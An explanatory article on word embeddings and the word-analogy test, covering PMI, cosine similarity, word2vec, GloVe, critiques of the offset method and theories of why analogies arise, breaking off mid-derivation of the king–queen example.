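# Word Analogies and Bias in Word Embeddings

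## How a word becomes a vector

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed list of numbers, called the word's vector. The vector represents a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, usually a few hundred. A program computes the numbers from a large body of text (a corpus) by tracking which words appear near each other. Words with similar uses end up close together, so *cherry* is near *strawberry* and *France* is near *Italy*.

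Embeddings spread through language software after 2013, when a team at Google published word2vec, a fast program for producing them. They became famous because subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a result close to the vector for *queen*. By 2016 researchers had found that the same arithmetic paired *father* with *doctor* and *mother* with *nurse*. Language models now compute a new vector for a word from the sentence around it (a contextual embedding), though they too start from a table of fixed vectors. Both the analogies and the stereotypes come from the numbers in such a table, so explaining them requires knowing how those numbers are produced.

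### Meaning from neighbours

Word vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Several linguists arrived at it in the 1950s, and J. R. Firth gave it its slogan in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, illustrated the idea with the words *oculist*, *eye-doctor* and *lawyer*. English speakers asked to replace *oculist* in a sentence about having one's eyes examined will almost always offer *eye-doctor*. The exceptions are odd sentences that contrast the two words, such as one explaining that an oculist is an eye-doctor with a fancier name. *Lawyer* fits some of the same sentences but fails in many others. Harris proposed that how much two words differ in meaning roughly corresponds to how much their surroundings differ.

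People learn words this way too. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of *ongchoi*. A reader new to the word who sees sentences in which ongchoi is sautéed with garlic, served over rice and described as having leaves will guess that it is a green vegetable similar to spinach. That is a good guess, though the reader could not learn from those sentences that the plant is a relative of morning glory.

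Harris described a correlation between meaning and surroundings, but he said that a linguist cannot fully define a word's meaning from the words it occurs with. His description of a word's surroundings also included the position of each neighbouring element. Most embedding methods discard position and record only whether a word was nearby.

### Counting, and correcting for chance

The simplest embedding is a table of counts. Two words co-occur when they appear within a few words of each other, for example within four words on either side. Jurafsky and Martin print these counts from Wikipedia, with totals that pretend, for ease of calculation, that no other words exist:

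| | pie | sugar | data | computer | result | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 25 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 486 |
| strawberry | 60 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| digital | 5 | 4 | 1,683 | 1,670 | 85 | 3,447 |
| information | 5 | 13 | 3,982 | 3,325 | 378 | 7,703 |
| total | 512 | 61 | 5,673 | 4,997 | 473 | 11,716 |

Each row is already a vector. The vectors for the fruits are similar, and so are those for the two computing words. But raw counts are misleading because common words co-occur with many other words. *Information* occurs with *data* nine times as often as *cherry* occurs with *pie*, even though *cherry* and *pie* are clearly more closely associated.

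Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It is the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than they would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

For *cherry* and *pie*, the count expected by chance is 486 × 512 / 11,716, or about 21 co-occurrences. The table has 442, nearly 21 times as many, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio gives a PMI of 4.38. *Information* and *data* co-occur 3,982 times, against about 3,730 expected by chance, so their PMI is only 0.09. *Cherry* and *computer* co-occur twice, against about 207 expected by chance, so their PMI is −6.7.

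Negative PMI values are unreliable unless the corpus is enormous, so many systems replace them with zero. PMI is also biased toward rare words. The highest value in this table, 5.51, is for *strawberry* and *sugar*, which co-occur 19 times where chance predicts less than one.

### Measuring how close two words are

To compare two rows, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. One multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divides by the lengths of both:

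cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

In the columns *pie*, *data* and *computer*, *cherry* has the counts (442, 8, 2) and *information* has (5, 3982, 3325). Their dot product is 442×5 + 8×3982 + 2×3325 = 40,716. Their lengths are about 442 and 5,188, and dividing the dot product by the product of the lengths gives a cosine of 0.018, which is close to a right angle. *Digital* and *information* have a cosine of 0.996, so they point in almost the same direction. Without dividing by length, frequent words would look similar to everything, because their large counts make their vectors long. Cosine ranges from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions), but raw counts are never negative, so their cosine cannot fall below 0.

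### From fifty thousand columns to three hundred

A real table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, perhaps 50,000, and most cells are empty. It also treats *car* and *automobile* as unrelated columns, so if one word often appears beside *car* and another often appears beside *automobile*, the table doesn't capture that similarity.

Compression helps with both problems. Singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra procedure, finds the directions along which the rows of a table vary most. Keeping the first 300 or so and describing each word by its position along them largely merges columns that rise and fall together. By 1990 researchers were doing this with tables of words against documents, under the name latent semantic analysis, and soon afterwards with tables of words against words. The raw counts have to be scaled down first, or the most common words dominate the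 result. In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) got much better vectors by taking the logarithm of the counts before compressing. Theıfigure of 300 isn't special, and in their own system the gains became small above roughly 200 dimensions.

After compression, the columns no longer have labels. The count table has a column for *pie*, but no single number in the compressed table stands for pie or for gender, so anyone looking for gender there has to estimate a direction for it from examples.

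### word2vec: predicting the neighbours

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) produced short vectors without building the big table. Earlier neural networks had learned word vectors as a by-product of predicting text, and spent most of their computing time in a hidden layer between input and output. The Google team removed that layer to make training faster. The simpler model could learn good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day, and the team went on to train on a Google News corpus of about 6 billion words.

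word2vec comes in two versions. One, the continuous bag-of-words model, predicts a word from the average of the words around it. The other, skip-gram, takes a word and predicts its neighbours. The version of skip-gram that most people use includes a shortcut, negative sampling, from the same group's second paper. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, take a reader through one step of it, using the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam".

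Every word starts with two random vectors, one for its role as the target and one for its role as a neighbour. The program picks a target, *apricot*, and a real neighbour, *jam*. It also draws some noise words at random from the vocabulary, say *matrix* and *Tolstoy*. For each pair it takes the dot product of the target vector w and the neighbour vector c and turns it into a probability that the pair is real:

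P(real) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w))

The program then adjusts the vectors so that the probability rises for *jam* and falls for *matrix* and *Tolstoy*. The size of the adjustment depends on the size of the error. If the dot product of *apricot* and *jam* is 0, the program gives the pair a probability of 0.5, so the error is 0.5 and the vectors move substantially towards each other. If the dot product is already 4, the probability is 0.98 and the vectors barely move. After many millions of these steps, the program keeps the vectors and discards the predictions, which were only needed for training.

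*Oculist* and *eye-doctor* end up with similar vectors even if no sentence contains both, because training pulls each of them towards *eyes* and *examined*.

Some details of the training correct for word frequency, as PMI does. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), the second paper, points out that a model learns much more from seeing *France* near *Paris* than from seeing *France* near *the*. So the program skips each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the corpus and t is a small threshold such as 0.00001. A word that makes up one per cent of the text loses about 97 per cent of its occurrences. The program also picks a random window size for each target, up to ten words in the 2013 experiments, so close neighbours enter the training more often than distant ones.

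### GloVe: fitting the counts

Pennington and colleagues, at Stanford, returned to the count table. They started from the idea that ratios of co-occurrence are more informative than the raw figures. In a corpus of 6 billion words, *water* appears near *ice* about sixteen times as often as *solid* does, but this is not very informative about ice in particular because *water* is also common near *steam*. Dividing each word's figure for *ice* by its figure for *steam* corrects for this, giving ratios of 8.9 for *solid*, 0.085 for *gas*, 1.36 for *water* and 0.96 for *fashion*. The words with ratios far from 1 are the ones that distinguish ice from steam.

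GloVe looks for vectors that reproduce such ratios. For every word i and neighbour k that co-occur, it tries to satisfy

wᵢ · cₖ + bᵢ + bₖ ≈ log(count of i with k)

where the two b terms are constants that soak up how common each word is. Write this down for *ice* and for *steam*, subtract, and the difference between their two vectors, multiplied with the vector for *solid*, gives the logarithm of the ratio (up to a constant). No fit is perfect, so the program minimises the squared error over all the filled cells, with less weight on rare pairs: a pair that co-occurred ten times gets about 18 per cent of the weight of one that co-occurred a hundred times, and above a hundred the weight stops growing. The window is ten words on each side, and a neighbour five words away adds one fifth to the count.

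Pennington and colleagues argue that the two programs are fundamentally similar, even though one guesses neighbours and the other fits a table, because both draw on the same co-occurrence statistics. Jurafsky and Martin report a supporting 2014 result by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg: word2vec can be seen as implicitly fitting a count table with a PMI-style weighting. I think this is the most useful fact about embeddings, because it means that an odd association in the vectors mainly reflects which words people write near each other.

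### What the vectors never see

Both programs take in only a sequence of words. They get no dictionary definitions, no pictures or taste of cherries, and no information about who wrote a sentence or why. Words from jokes, lies and news reports all add to the same counts.

word2vec and GloVe also ignore some information in the text. They treat each word as an indivisible symbol, so before training *dog* is no closer to *dogs* than to *Tuesday*. (A later program, fastText, also uses short strings of letters within words.) Each spelling gets one vector, so *mouse* the animal and *mouse* the device share one. Which words are closest also depends on the size of the window. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment in which the nearest words to *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter books, were other fictional schools with a window of two words on each side, but *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy* with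 a window of five. A high cosine can therefore mean that two words name the same kind of thing or that they are part of the same story, and it is impossible to tell which from the number alone.

Researchers disagree about whether these vectors fully capture meaning. Sahlgren (2021) argues that they do capture linguistic meaning fully, under the assumptions of the distributional approach. This claim is much stronger than Harris's, and it depends heavily on the word "linguistic". Someone who thinks that knowing what a cherry is includes knowing how it tastes could accept the argument and still find the vector incomplete.

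### The offset method

The offset method, or 3CosAdd, is used to solve analogies of the form "a is to a\* as b is to what?" It computes b − a + a\* and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Given *big*, *biggest* and *small*, it should return *smallest*. Standard code excludes the three question words as answers, because the nearest vector usually belongs to one of them or to a close variant.

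### Three things people mean by "bias"

In its loosest sense, bias is any statistical regularity that a model learns. For example, *cherry* often appears near *pie*, and a model that has learned this is biased towards *pie*. This bias is harmless, and word embeddings could not be learned without such regularities.

Most research on bias in embeddings studies a narrower set of regularities, those that match social stereotypes, such as women's names lying closer to words for the arts and men's names closer to words for mathematics. Identifying a stereotype takes human knowledge as well as the vectors. *Queen* and *nurse* both lie closer to *woman* than to *man*, but only the association with *nurse* comes from custom rather than the word's definition.

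Bias can also mean unequal treatment by a system. Jurafsky and Martin give the hypothetical example of a program that searches for job candidates and ranks documents lower when they contain women's names. They call this an allocational harm, because the system distributes something of value unfairly. They also recognise representational harm, in which a system demeans or ignores a group, so a stereotype may do harm even when no job or loan is at stake. To show that a stereotype in a set of word vectors leads to unequal treatment, one has to test the system that uses them.

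## King, man, woman, queen: what the analogy test measures

The king and queen example comes from Mikolov, Yih and Zweig's *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013). They trained a recurrent neural network, which reads text word by word and predicts the next word, on 320 million words of broadcast news, and took their vectors from it. They put together 8,000 questions about English grammar, such as "good is to best as smart is to what?", and answered them with the offset method.

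Their best vectors, which combined the output of several systems into lists of 1,600 numbers, gave the right word for 39.6 per cent of the questions. Verbs were easiest (62.2 per cent), followed by nouns (29.2) and adjectives (23.9). Latent semantic analysis, run on the same text, scored at most 16.5 per cent, and guessing would score well below one per cent. The result was surprising because the network had not been trained to solve analogies.

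The natural explanation was that the step from *man* to *woman* is the same as the step from *king* to *queen*, so the four words form a parallelogram and any three corners determine the fourth. Over the next five years, several researchers tested this and found a simpler explanation for a good part of the score, which is that the right answer is often already the nearest neighbour of a word in the question.

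### The formula and the exclusion rule

The offset method follows from the parallelogram. If b\* is the right answer to "a is to a\* as b is to what?" and both pairs differ in the same way, then b\* − b = a\* − a, so b\* = b − a + a\*. No word sits exactly at that point, so the program returns the nearest one:

answer = the word x, other than a, a\* and b, with the highest cos(x, b − a + a\*)

The phrase "other than a, a\* and b" is the exclusion rule, which Mikolov and colleagues mention once, in brackets. Under this rule, "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" can never return *doctor*, a problem that Nissim and colleagues later examined for gendered queries.

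### The Google questions

The most widely used analogy test was released with word2vec. Mikolov and colleagues listed pairs of related words by hand, then combined the pairs into questions. For example, 68 American cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions. The set has 19,544 questions covering 14 relations. Nine relations are grammatical (*easy* and *easiest*, *mouse* and *mice*) and account for 10,675 questions. The other five cover facts and family terms (*Athens* and *Greece*, *Angola* and *kwanza*, *brother* and *sister*) and account for 8,869.

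An answer is correct only if it exactly matches the expected word, so synonyms count as mistakes. The best vectors in the 2013 paper scored 65.6 per cent, and Pennington and colleagues later reached about 75 per cent with GloVe. The mistakes are often reasonable. Given Japan and *sushi*, one set of vectors returned *bratwurst* for Germany and *pizza* for the USA, though it also returned *tapas*, which are Spanish, for France.

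An overall score on this set is hard to interpret because some relations have far more questions than others. Countries and capitals supply 5,030 questions, while family terms supply 506. *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) reports that the same GloVe vectors score 79.6 per cent when every question counts equally and 67.8 per cent when every relation counts equally.

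Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, also found that every word in the test set appears in at least two positions, so a program can ignore the 300,000-word vocabulary and choose among 905 words. Church wrote a program that cheated by exploiting such regularities, and it scored 98.7 per cent. When Church used Google's released vectors without cheating, accuracy ranged from 91 per cent on comparatives (*young* and *younger*) down to 29 per cent on turning adjectives into adverbs. Church also tried 190 questions adapted from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, such as "audacious is to boldness as sanctimonious is to what?" (*hypocrisy*). The program got only 1 per cent right using the vectors, but it had to search the whole vocabulary, while students chose from five options.

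### Three similarities

The offset method looks like a journey through space, but Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that it can be written without any journey. If all vectors have length 1, the cosine between x and the point b − a + a\* is their dot product divided by the length of b − a + a\*. That length is the same for every candidate x, so it cannot affect which one wins. The dot product splits into three parts, which leaves

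cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a\*)

The program looks for a word that is similar to *king* and *woman* but not to *man*. Church reports that *queen* has a similarity of 0.65 to *king*, 0.32 to *woman* and 0.17 to *man*. *Queen* ranks first, followed by *monarch*, *princess*, *crown prince*, *prince*, *kings*, *queen consort*, *queens*, *sultan* and *monarchy*. All of these words relate to royalty, but several are male, because high similarity to *king* can make up for low similarity to *woman*. *Kings*, for example, has a similarity of only 0.06 to *woman* but ranks sixth because its similarity to *king* is 0.71.

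Levy and Goldberg saw this imbalance as a defect in the formula. Their example is "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", where the offset method returns *Mosul*, another Iraqi city. They proposed multiplying the similarities instead of adding them, a variant known as 3CosMul:

cos(x, b) × cos(x, a\*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero, and for vectors with negative cosines the program first rescales all cosines to lie between 0 and 1. These are the figures for the two candidates, from vectors of PMI-weighted counts:

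| | to Baghdad | to England | to London | offset method | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.244 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.206 | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

*Iraq* is much more similar to *England* than *Mosul* is, in relative terms, because Iraq and England are both countries. But both similarities are tiny, so the difference between them hardly affects a sum. Multiplying the similarities, as 3CosMul does, gives that difference more weight. On the Google set, 3CosMul raised accuracy from 62.7 to 66.7 per cent for word2vec vectors and from 45.1 to 68.2 per cent for count vectors, which put the count vectors slightly ahead. The analogies are therefore present in ordinary co-occurrence counts, and the neural network preserves them.

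Levy and Goldberg also tested a more literal version of the parallelogram, called PairDirection, which returns the word x for which x − b points most nearly in the same direction as a\* − a, regardless of length. On the Google set it scored 14.5 per cent with word2vec vectors, against 62.7 for the offset method. They explain that for *man*, *woman* and *king*, it tends to find female words that need not be royal. PairDirection did better than the offset method, 44.8 to 38.5 per cent, on a 2012 task in which programs only had to rank a given list of word pairs. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had used PairDirection for their own results on that task, though their paper did not mention this. Direction alone helps somewhat when the candidates are already sensible, but searching a whole vocabulary also requires the answer to be near b.

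### Answers without the analogy

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the Google questions on word2vec vectors with the exclusion rule switched off. The nearest word to b − a + a\* was b itself in 93 per cent of cases and a\* in another 5 per cent. All other words, including the right answer, accounted for the remaining 2 per cent. The sum usually moves too little from b to end up closer to any other word.

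As Linzen points out, people leave out the question words too. Nobody who understands the puzzle answers "king" to "man is to woman as king is to what?" The rule is therefore fair if the aim is to get good answers. But people apply it because they understand the puzzle, and a program applies it because someone coded it in. Neither reason concerns where the vectors lie, which is what the parallelogram claim is about.

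Linzen then put the exclusion rule back and removed parts of the formula instead:

| Procedure | Returns the word nearest to |
|---|---|
| Offset method | b − a + a\* |
| Ignore-a | b + a\* |
| Only-b | b |
| Add-opposite | b + a − a\* |

Only-b ignores the first pair of words in the analogy. For "banana is to bananas as dog is to what?", it returns the nearest neighbour of *dog*. On plurals this was right 70 per cent of the time, because the nearest neighbour of a singular noun is usually its plural. Add-opposite applies the step from *banana* to *bananas* in reverse, which should lead away from the plural, but it was still right 45 per cent of the time. *Banana* and *bananas* are so close that the step between them is tiny, and moving that far from *dog* in any direction leaves *dogs* as the nearest word.

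Plurals are an extreme case. Averaged over the 14 relations, the offset method scored 60 per cent, Ignore-a about 31 and Only-b about 24, and the offset method beat these baselines on every relation. So a and a\* contribute to the score, and they account for most of it on superlatives, where the baselines did poorly.

Linzen's last test reversed the questions. "Chicago is to Illinois as Stockton is to what?" becomes "Illinois is to Chicago as California is to what?" The step has the same length and the opposite direction, so a method that relied only on the step should do equally well. Accuracy on cities and states fell from 69 to 17 per cent, but some of that drop could be expected because California has many cities and the answer key accepts only one. Well-known capitals provide better evidence, because a country usually has only one capital and accuracy still fell from 90 to 53 per cent.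 Across relations, the offset method tended to lose more accuracy where Only-b also lost more (a correlation of 0.72), which suggests that both depend on how many other words lie close to the answer.

Linzen ran the tests on three sets of vectors, which differed only in the window of neighbouring words used in training. The vectors with the narrowest window, two words on each side, had the lowest overall score, 53 per cent, but the largest lead over the baselines. They therefore gave the most evidence of consistent offsets, but anyone choosing vectors by overall score would have rejected them.

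### Forty relations

The relations in the Google set are also easy ones. *Analogy-based detection of morphological and semantic relations with word embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced the broader Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, giving 98,000 questions. Ten relations are inflections (*follow* and *follows*), and ten are derivations that build one word from another (*argue* and *argument*). Another ten are dictionary relations such as synonyms, opposites and parts (*car* and *engine*), and the last ten are facts about the world (*fox* and *den*).

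Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, ran the offset method on BATS with published GloVe vectors. It got 26.1 per cent of the questions right: 59.5 per cent of the inflections, 26.3 of the world facts, 10.2 of the dictionary relations and 8.2 of the derivations. (The body of the paper gives three of these as 0.59%, 0.26% and 0.08%. Those are proportions with a stray percent sign, and the appendix has the correct figures.)

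They then sorted the questions by the cosine similarity between b and the right answer:

| Similarity of b to the answer | Share of questions, GloVe (%) | Accuracy, GloVe (%) | Accuracy, word2vec (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 11.0 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 14.0 | 12.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 15.9 | 17.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 14.0 | 29.7 | 27.2 |
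| 0.6–0.7 | 10.1 | 56.2 | 57.8 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 10.3 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 3.1 | 85.5 | 83.5 |

For GloVe, questions with a similarity of 0.6 or more account for under a quarter of the test but about three fifths of the correct answers. With word2vec, the method hardly works below 0.5. Inflected forms such as *follow* and *follows* lie close together, while derived forms such as *argue* and *argument* tend to lie further apart, which explains much of why the first group is easy and the second hard. It may not explain all of it, because the table mixes forty relations, and those with close pairs could also have more regular offsets.

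Rogers and colleagues have other evidence that the offsets are irregular. They asked which word relates to *marry* as *reacquire* does to *acquire*, then repeated the question with nine other *re-* verbs as the example. The right answer, *remarry*, and its distance from *marry* were the same each time, so any change in the result must come from the example pair. Only *apply* and *reapply* produced *remarry*. The others gave *marries* or *marrying* three times each, and *fiancée*, *betrothed* and *eloped* once each. The margins were often thin. With *invest* and *reinvest*, *marries* won by 0.59 to 0.57.

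Without the exclusion rule, accuracy on BATS dropped from 26.1 to 6.0 per cent. But that drop makes the offset method look worse than it is. For inflections, the right answer came first in only 10.5 per cent of cases but was among the top three in 72.2 per cent. So the sum is often close to the right answer, but one or two question words are closer. The rule can also exclude the correct answer, as in "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where the answer is *white*.

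Some analogy questions have no single correct answer. Rogers and colleagues give the example "trout is to river as lion is to what?", where *den*, *savanna*, *zoo* and *circus* are all defensible. BATS accepts several answers for some questions, but no list can cover every defensible answer.

### Equal lengths and flat pictures

Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, objected to two further habits. One is normalisation, which means stretching or shrinking every vector to length 1 before the test. GloVe's 300-number vectors have an average length of about 5, and they vary, so normalising them discards information that the training put there. These are Schluter's results on the Google set:

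| Numbers per vector | Standard test (%) | Without normalisation (%) | Without the exclusion rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.2 | 20.6 | 30.4 |
| 100 | 63.2 | 49.9 | 33.5 |
| 300 | 71.9 | 65.3 | 19.4 |

Normalisation is the milder of the two problems. It matters a lot for vectors with few dimensions but much less for the 300-dimensional vectors that most people use. Cosine ignores the length of the candidate word's vector anyway, so normalising only gives a, a\* and b equal weight in the sum. That seems reasonable, though a paper should report it. The exclusion rule matters more as the number of dimensions increases. The vectors with the most dimensions score highest with the rule and lowest without it, so scores on the standard test can improve while dependence on the rule grows.

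Schluter also criticizes the familiar picture in which parallel lines join countries to their capitals. To draw 300 dimensions on a page, researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the two directions along which the chosen words vary most. Ten countries and ten capitals form two clusters, so the main direction of variation is likely to run from one cluster to the other. Lines between the clusters will then look roughly parallel even if countries are matched with the wrong capitals. The picture is therefore good evidence that countries and capitals form separate groups, but poor evidence that France and Paris differ in the same way as Japan and Tokyo.

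Schluter makes the same point with a thought experiment. The vectors for *Dane*, *Frenchman* and *Spaniard* lie close together. Shuffling them among the three words leaves the average similarity within the group unchanged, but "Danish is to Dane as French is to what?" now gets the wrong answer. Training that only grouped similar words together would therefore give no reason to expect analogies, and Schluter concludes that they come about more or less by chance. That conclusion is too strong, because chance would produce almost no correct answers, and Schluter's own 300-dimensional vectors got 19.4 per cent right even with the question words allowed as answers. Something in the co-occurrence counts must place *Dane* in a fairly regular position relative to *Danish*.

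### What the offset adds

The best measurement of that regularity comes from Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*. They pooled four test sets into 152,251 questions and measured how much the offset method improves on plain similarity. They scored each question by the reciprocal of the right answer's rank among all words, so first place scores 1, second place 0.5 and tenth place 0.1. The baseline used the answer's rank by similarity to b or to a\*, whichever was better. This baseline is demanding because a program could not know in advance which of the two to pick.

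The average gain over the baseline was 0.42 for named entities such as countries and capitals, 0.35 for inflections and 0.11 for derivations. It was zero for all other relations of meaning, including synonyms, opposites and parts. The one clear exception in that last group was pairs of male and female words, with gains of 0.32 on the Google pairs and 0.24 on the BATS pairs. Finley and colleagues note that *king* and *queen* come from this category. The example that made the method famous is real but unrepresentative of relations between word meanings.

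A high score on the Google set shows that related words lie close together and that, for capitals, inflections and male–female pairs, the offsets between paired words are similar enough to be useful. It does not show that *king* − *man* + *woman* equals *queen*, or that relations in general have their own directions. A single total mixes nearness with regular offsets, so researchers can only separate the two by also reporting a baseline such as Only-b, as Linzen recommends.

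A low score is just as easy to misread, because the vectors may contain a relation that the offset method misses. Drozd and colleagues tested this by giving the program many example pairs instead of one. Their simpler method averages the offsets of all the examples, which reduces the effect of individual words' quirks, such as *queen* also being the name of a rock band. Mikolov and colleagues had already gained about 10 percentage points by averaging ten examples.

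The more successful method, LRCos, does without offsets. To answer the *king* question, it trains a classifier on known female words, with male words and random words as counterexamples. It then multiplies each candidate's probability of belonging to the female class by its similarity to *king*, and returns the word with the highest product. With word2vec's skip-gram vectors on BATS, the results were:

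| Relations | Offset method (%) | LRCos (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 61.0 | 87.2 |
| Derivations | 11.2 | 45.6 |
| World facts | 26.5 | 43.6 |
| Dictionary relations | 9.1 | 15.4 |

The comparison is uneven, since LRCos uses about fifty examples and the offset method uses one. But it shows that most of the information about derivations that LRCos used was already in the vectors, and that the offset method failed to recover it. LRCos also does not need the exclusion rule. Using GloVe vectors, Rogers and colleagues measured its accuracy at 44.3 per cent with the rule and 44.7 per cent without it. Like the offset method, LRCos depends on nearness, and its accuracy falls below 2 per cent when b and the answer are least alike. It also helps little with synonyms, because there is no class of "words that are synonyms" for a classifier to learn.

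The choice of method can change which embedding scores higher. On the Google set, Drozd and colleagues found that GloVe scored 79.6 per cent and skip-gram 75.1 per cent with the offset method, but with LRCos GloVe scored 73.7 per cent and skip-gram 79.8 per cent.

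## Why counting neighbouring words produces analogies

GloVe and word2vec learn only from how often words appear near each other, so any similarity between the vector from *man* to *woman* and the vector from *king* to *queen* must come from those counts.

### Equal ratios become equal offsets

The simplest explanation uses the same ratios that led Pennington and colleagues to GloVe. Suppose, with invented figures, that *beard* is four times as common near *man* as near *woman*, and also four times as common near *king* as near *queen*. *Throne* is much more common near the two royal words, but it favours neither *king* over *queen* nor *man* over *woman*. Now suppose that every word c in the vocabulary behaves like this:

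P(c near king) / P(c near queen) = P(c near man) / P(c near woman)

Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences. The PMI of *king* and c is the logarithm of P(c near king) / P(c), and P(c) cancels, which leaves

PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = PMI(man, c) − PMI(woman, c)

In every column of the PMI table, the entry for *king* minus the entry for *man* equals the entry for *queen* minus the entry for *woman*. The row for *king*, minus the row for *man*, plus the row for *woman*, therefore equals the row for *queen*. These four rows form a parallelogram before the table is compressed into short vectors, which is why Levy and Goldberg could solve analogies with plain PMI-weighted counts. Compression preserves the parallelogram as long as the short vector for a sum of rows is close to the sum of their short vectors.

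The argument so far does not explain why thousands of unrelated words would keep the same ratio for both pairs, as they would have to for the analogy to work.

### The paraphrase account

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, base their explanation on paraphrase. They say a word paraphrases a group of words if it has the same neighbours as the group does when all its members appear together. For example, *king* paraphrases {*man*, *royal*} if the words around *king* are the same as those around *man* and *royal* when those two appear together. They treat an analogy as a paraphrase between two pairs, so "man is to king as woman is to queen" means that {*man*, *queen*} paraphrases {*king*, *woman*}.

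The link to vector arithmetic comes from adding PMIs. If *king* and *woman* occur independently of each other, both in general and near c, the PMI of *king* and c plus the PMI of *woman* and c equals the PMI of c with the two words together. The same goes for *man* and *queen*. If each c has the same PMI with both pairs, the two sums are equal, so king + woman = man + queen, which is the offset formula rearranged.

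Real words do not meet these conditions exactly. Allen and Hospedales express the shortfall as error terms, one value for each neighbour c:

| Error term | Value for neighbour c | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase error | log [ P(c given man, queen) / P(c given king, woman) ] | how differently the two pairs attract c |
| Conditional dependence | log [ P(king, woman given c) / (P(king given c) × P(woman given c)) ] | whether *king* and *woman* attract or avoid each other near c |
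| Overall dependence | log [ P(king, woman) / (P(king) × P(woman)) ] | the same, over the whole text |

*Man* and *queen* also have dependence terms, which enter with the opposite sign. If the words in each pair depend on each other to a similar degree, these errors largely cancel.

With the errors included, the equation is true of any four words for which its terms are defined, whether or not they form an analogy. It explains analogies only if the paraphrase error is small for real analogies. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, measured this error on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16 per cent of the word pairs that the explanation needs, such as *king* and *woman*, appeared together within a five-word window, so the error terms were undefined for the rest. Yet word2vec vectors trained on the same text with the same window performed about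 as well as expected on BATS.

When a pair of words did appear together, Fournier and Dunbar ranked the pairs that can be formed from the 10,000 most common words by how well each paraphrased that pair. The pair from the analogy had an average rank worse than one million in 29 of the 30 relations they report. It should have ranked near the top if small paraphrase errors explained why analogies succeed.

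The corpus is small, so counts of how often three words occur together are unreliable. But word2vec trained on the same corpus using only pairs of words, so whatever makes its analogies work should be visible in the pair counts.

### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, proposed an explanation that needs only pair counts. They describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, feminine or masculine, noun or adjective. The idea comes from psychology experiments in which people characterise words by listing features. Each attribute has the value +1 or −1, and each multiplies the chance of co-occurrence by its own factor:

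P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × (factor for attribute 1) × (factor for attribute 2) × …

In the simplest version, the factor is 1 + s if the two words have the same value and 1 − s if they differ. The number s, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the attribute. If s is 0, the attribute has no effect on which words appear together.

The key assumption is that each factor does not depend on the word's other attributes, so being feminine shifts a word's neighbours in the same way whether or not the word is royal. *King* and *queen* then differ only in gender, so every factor except the one for gender cancels in the ratio of their co-occurrences with any word c. The same factor remains for *man* and *woman*. The model therefore implies the equal ratios that the earlier argument had to assume.

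The logarithm of a product is a sum, so PMI becomes a constant plus one term per attribute. Take a language with just two attributes, gender g (−1 masculine, +1 feminine) and royalty r (−1 common, +1 royal). Leaving out constants and using natural logarithms, let

PMI = 0.2·g·g′ + 0.6·r·r′

where g and r belong to one word and g′ and r′ to the other. Sharing a gender makes two words about 1.5 times as likely to co-occur as differing in gender does, and sharing a rank makes them about 3.3 times as likely. The full table is:

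| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| woman | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| king | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| queen | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Two numbers per word are enough to reproduce it. Give each word the vector (√0.2·g, √0.6·r), and the dot product of any two vectors is their entry in the table. *King* is (−0.45, 0.77), *man* is (−0.45, −0.77) and *woman* is (0.45, −0.77). Then

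king − man + woman = (−0.45 + 0.45 + 0.45, 0.77 + 0.77 − 0.77) = (0.45, 0.77)

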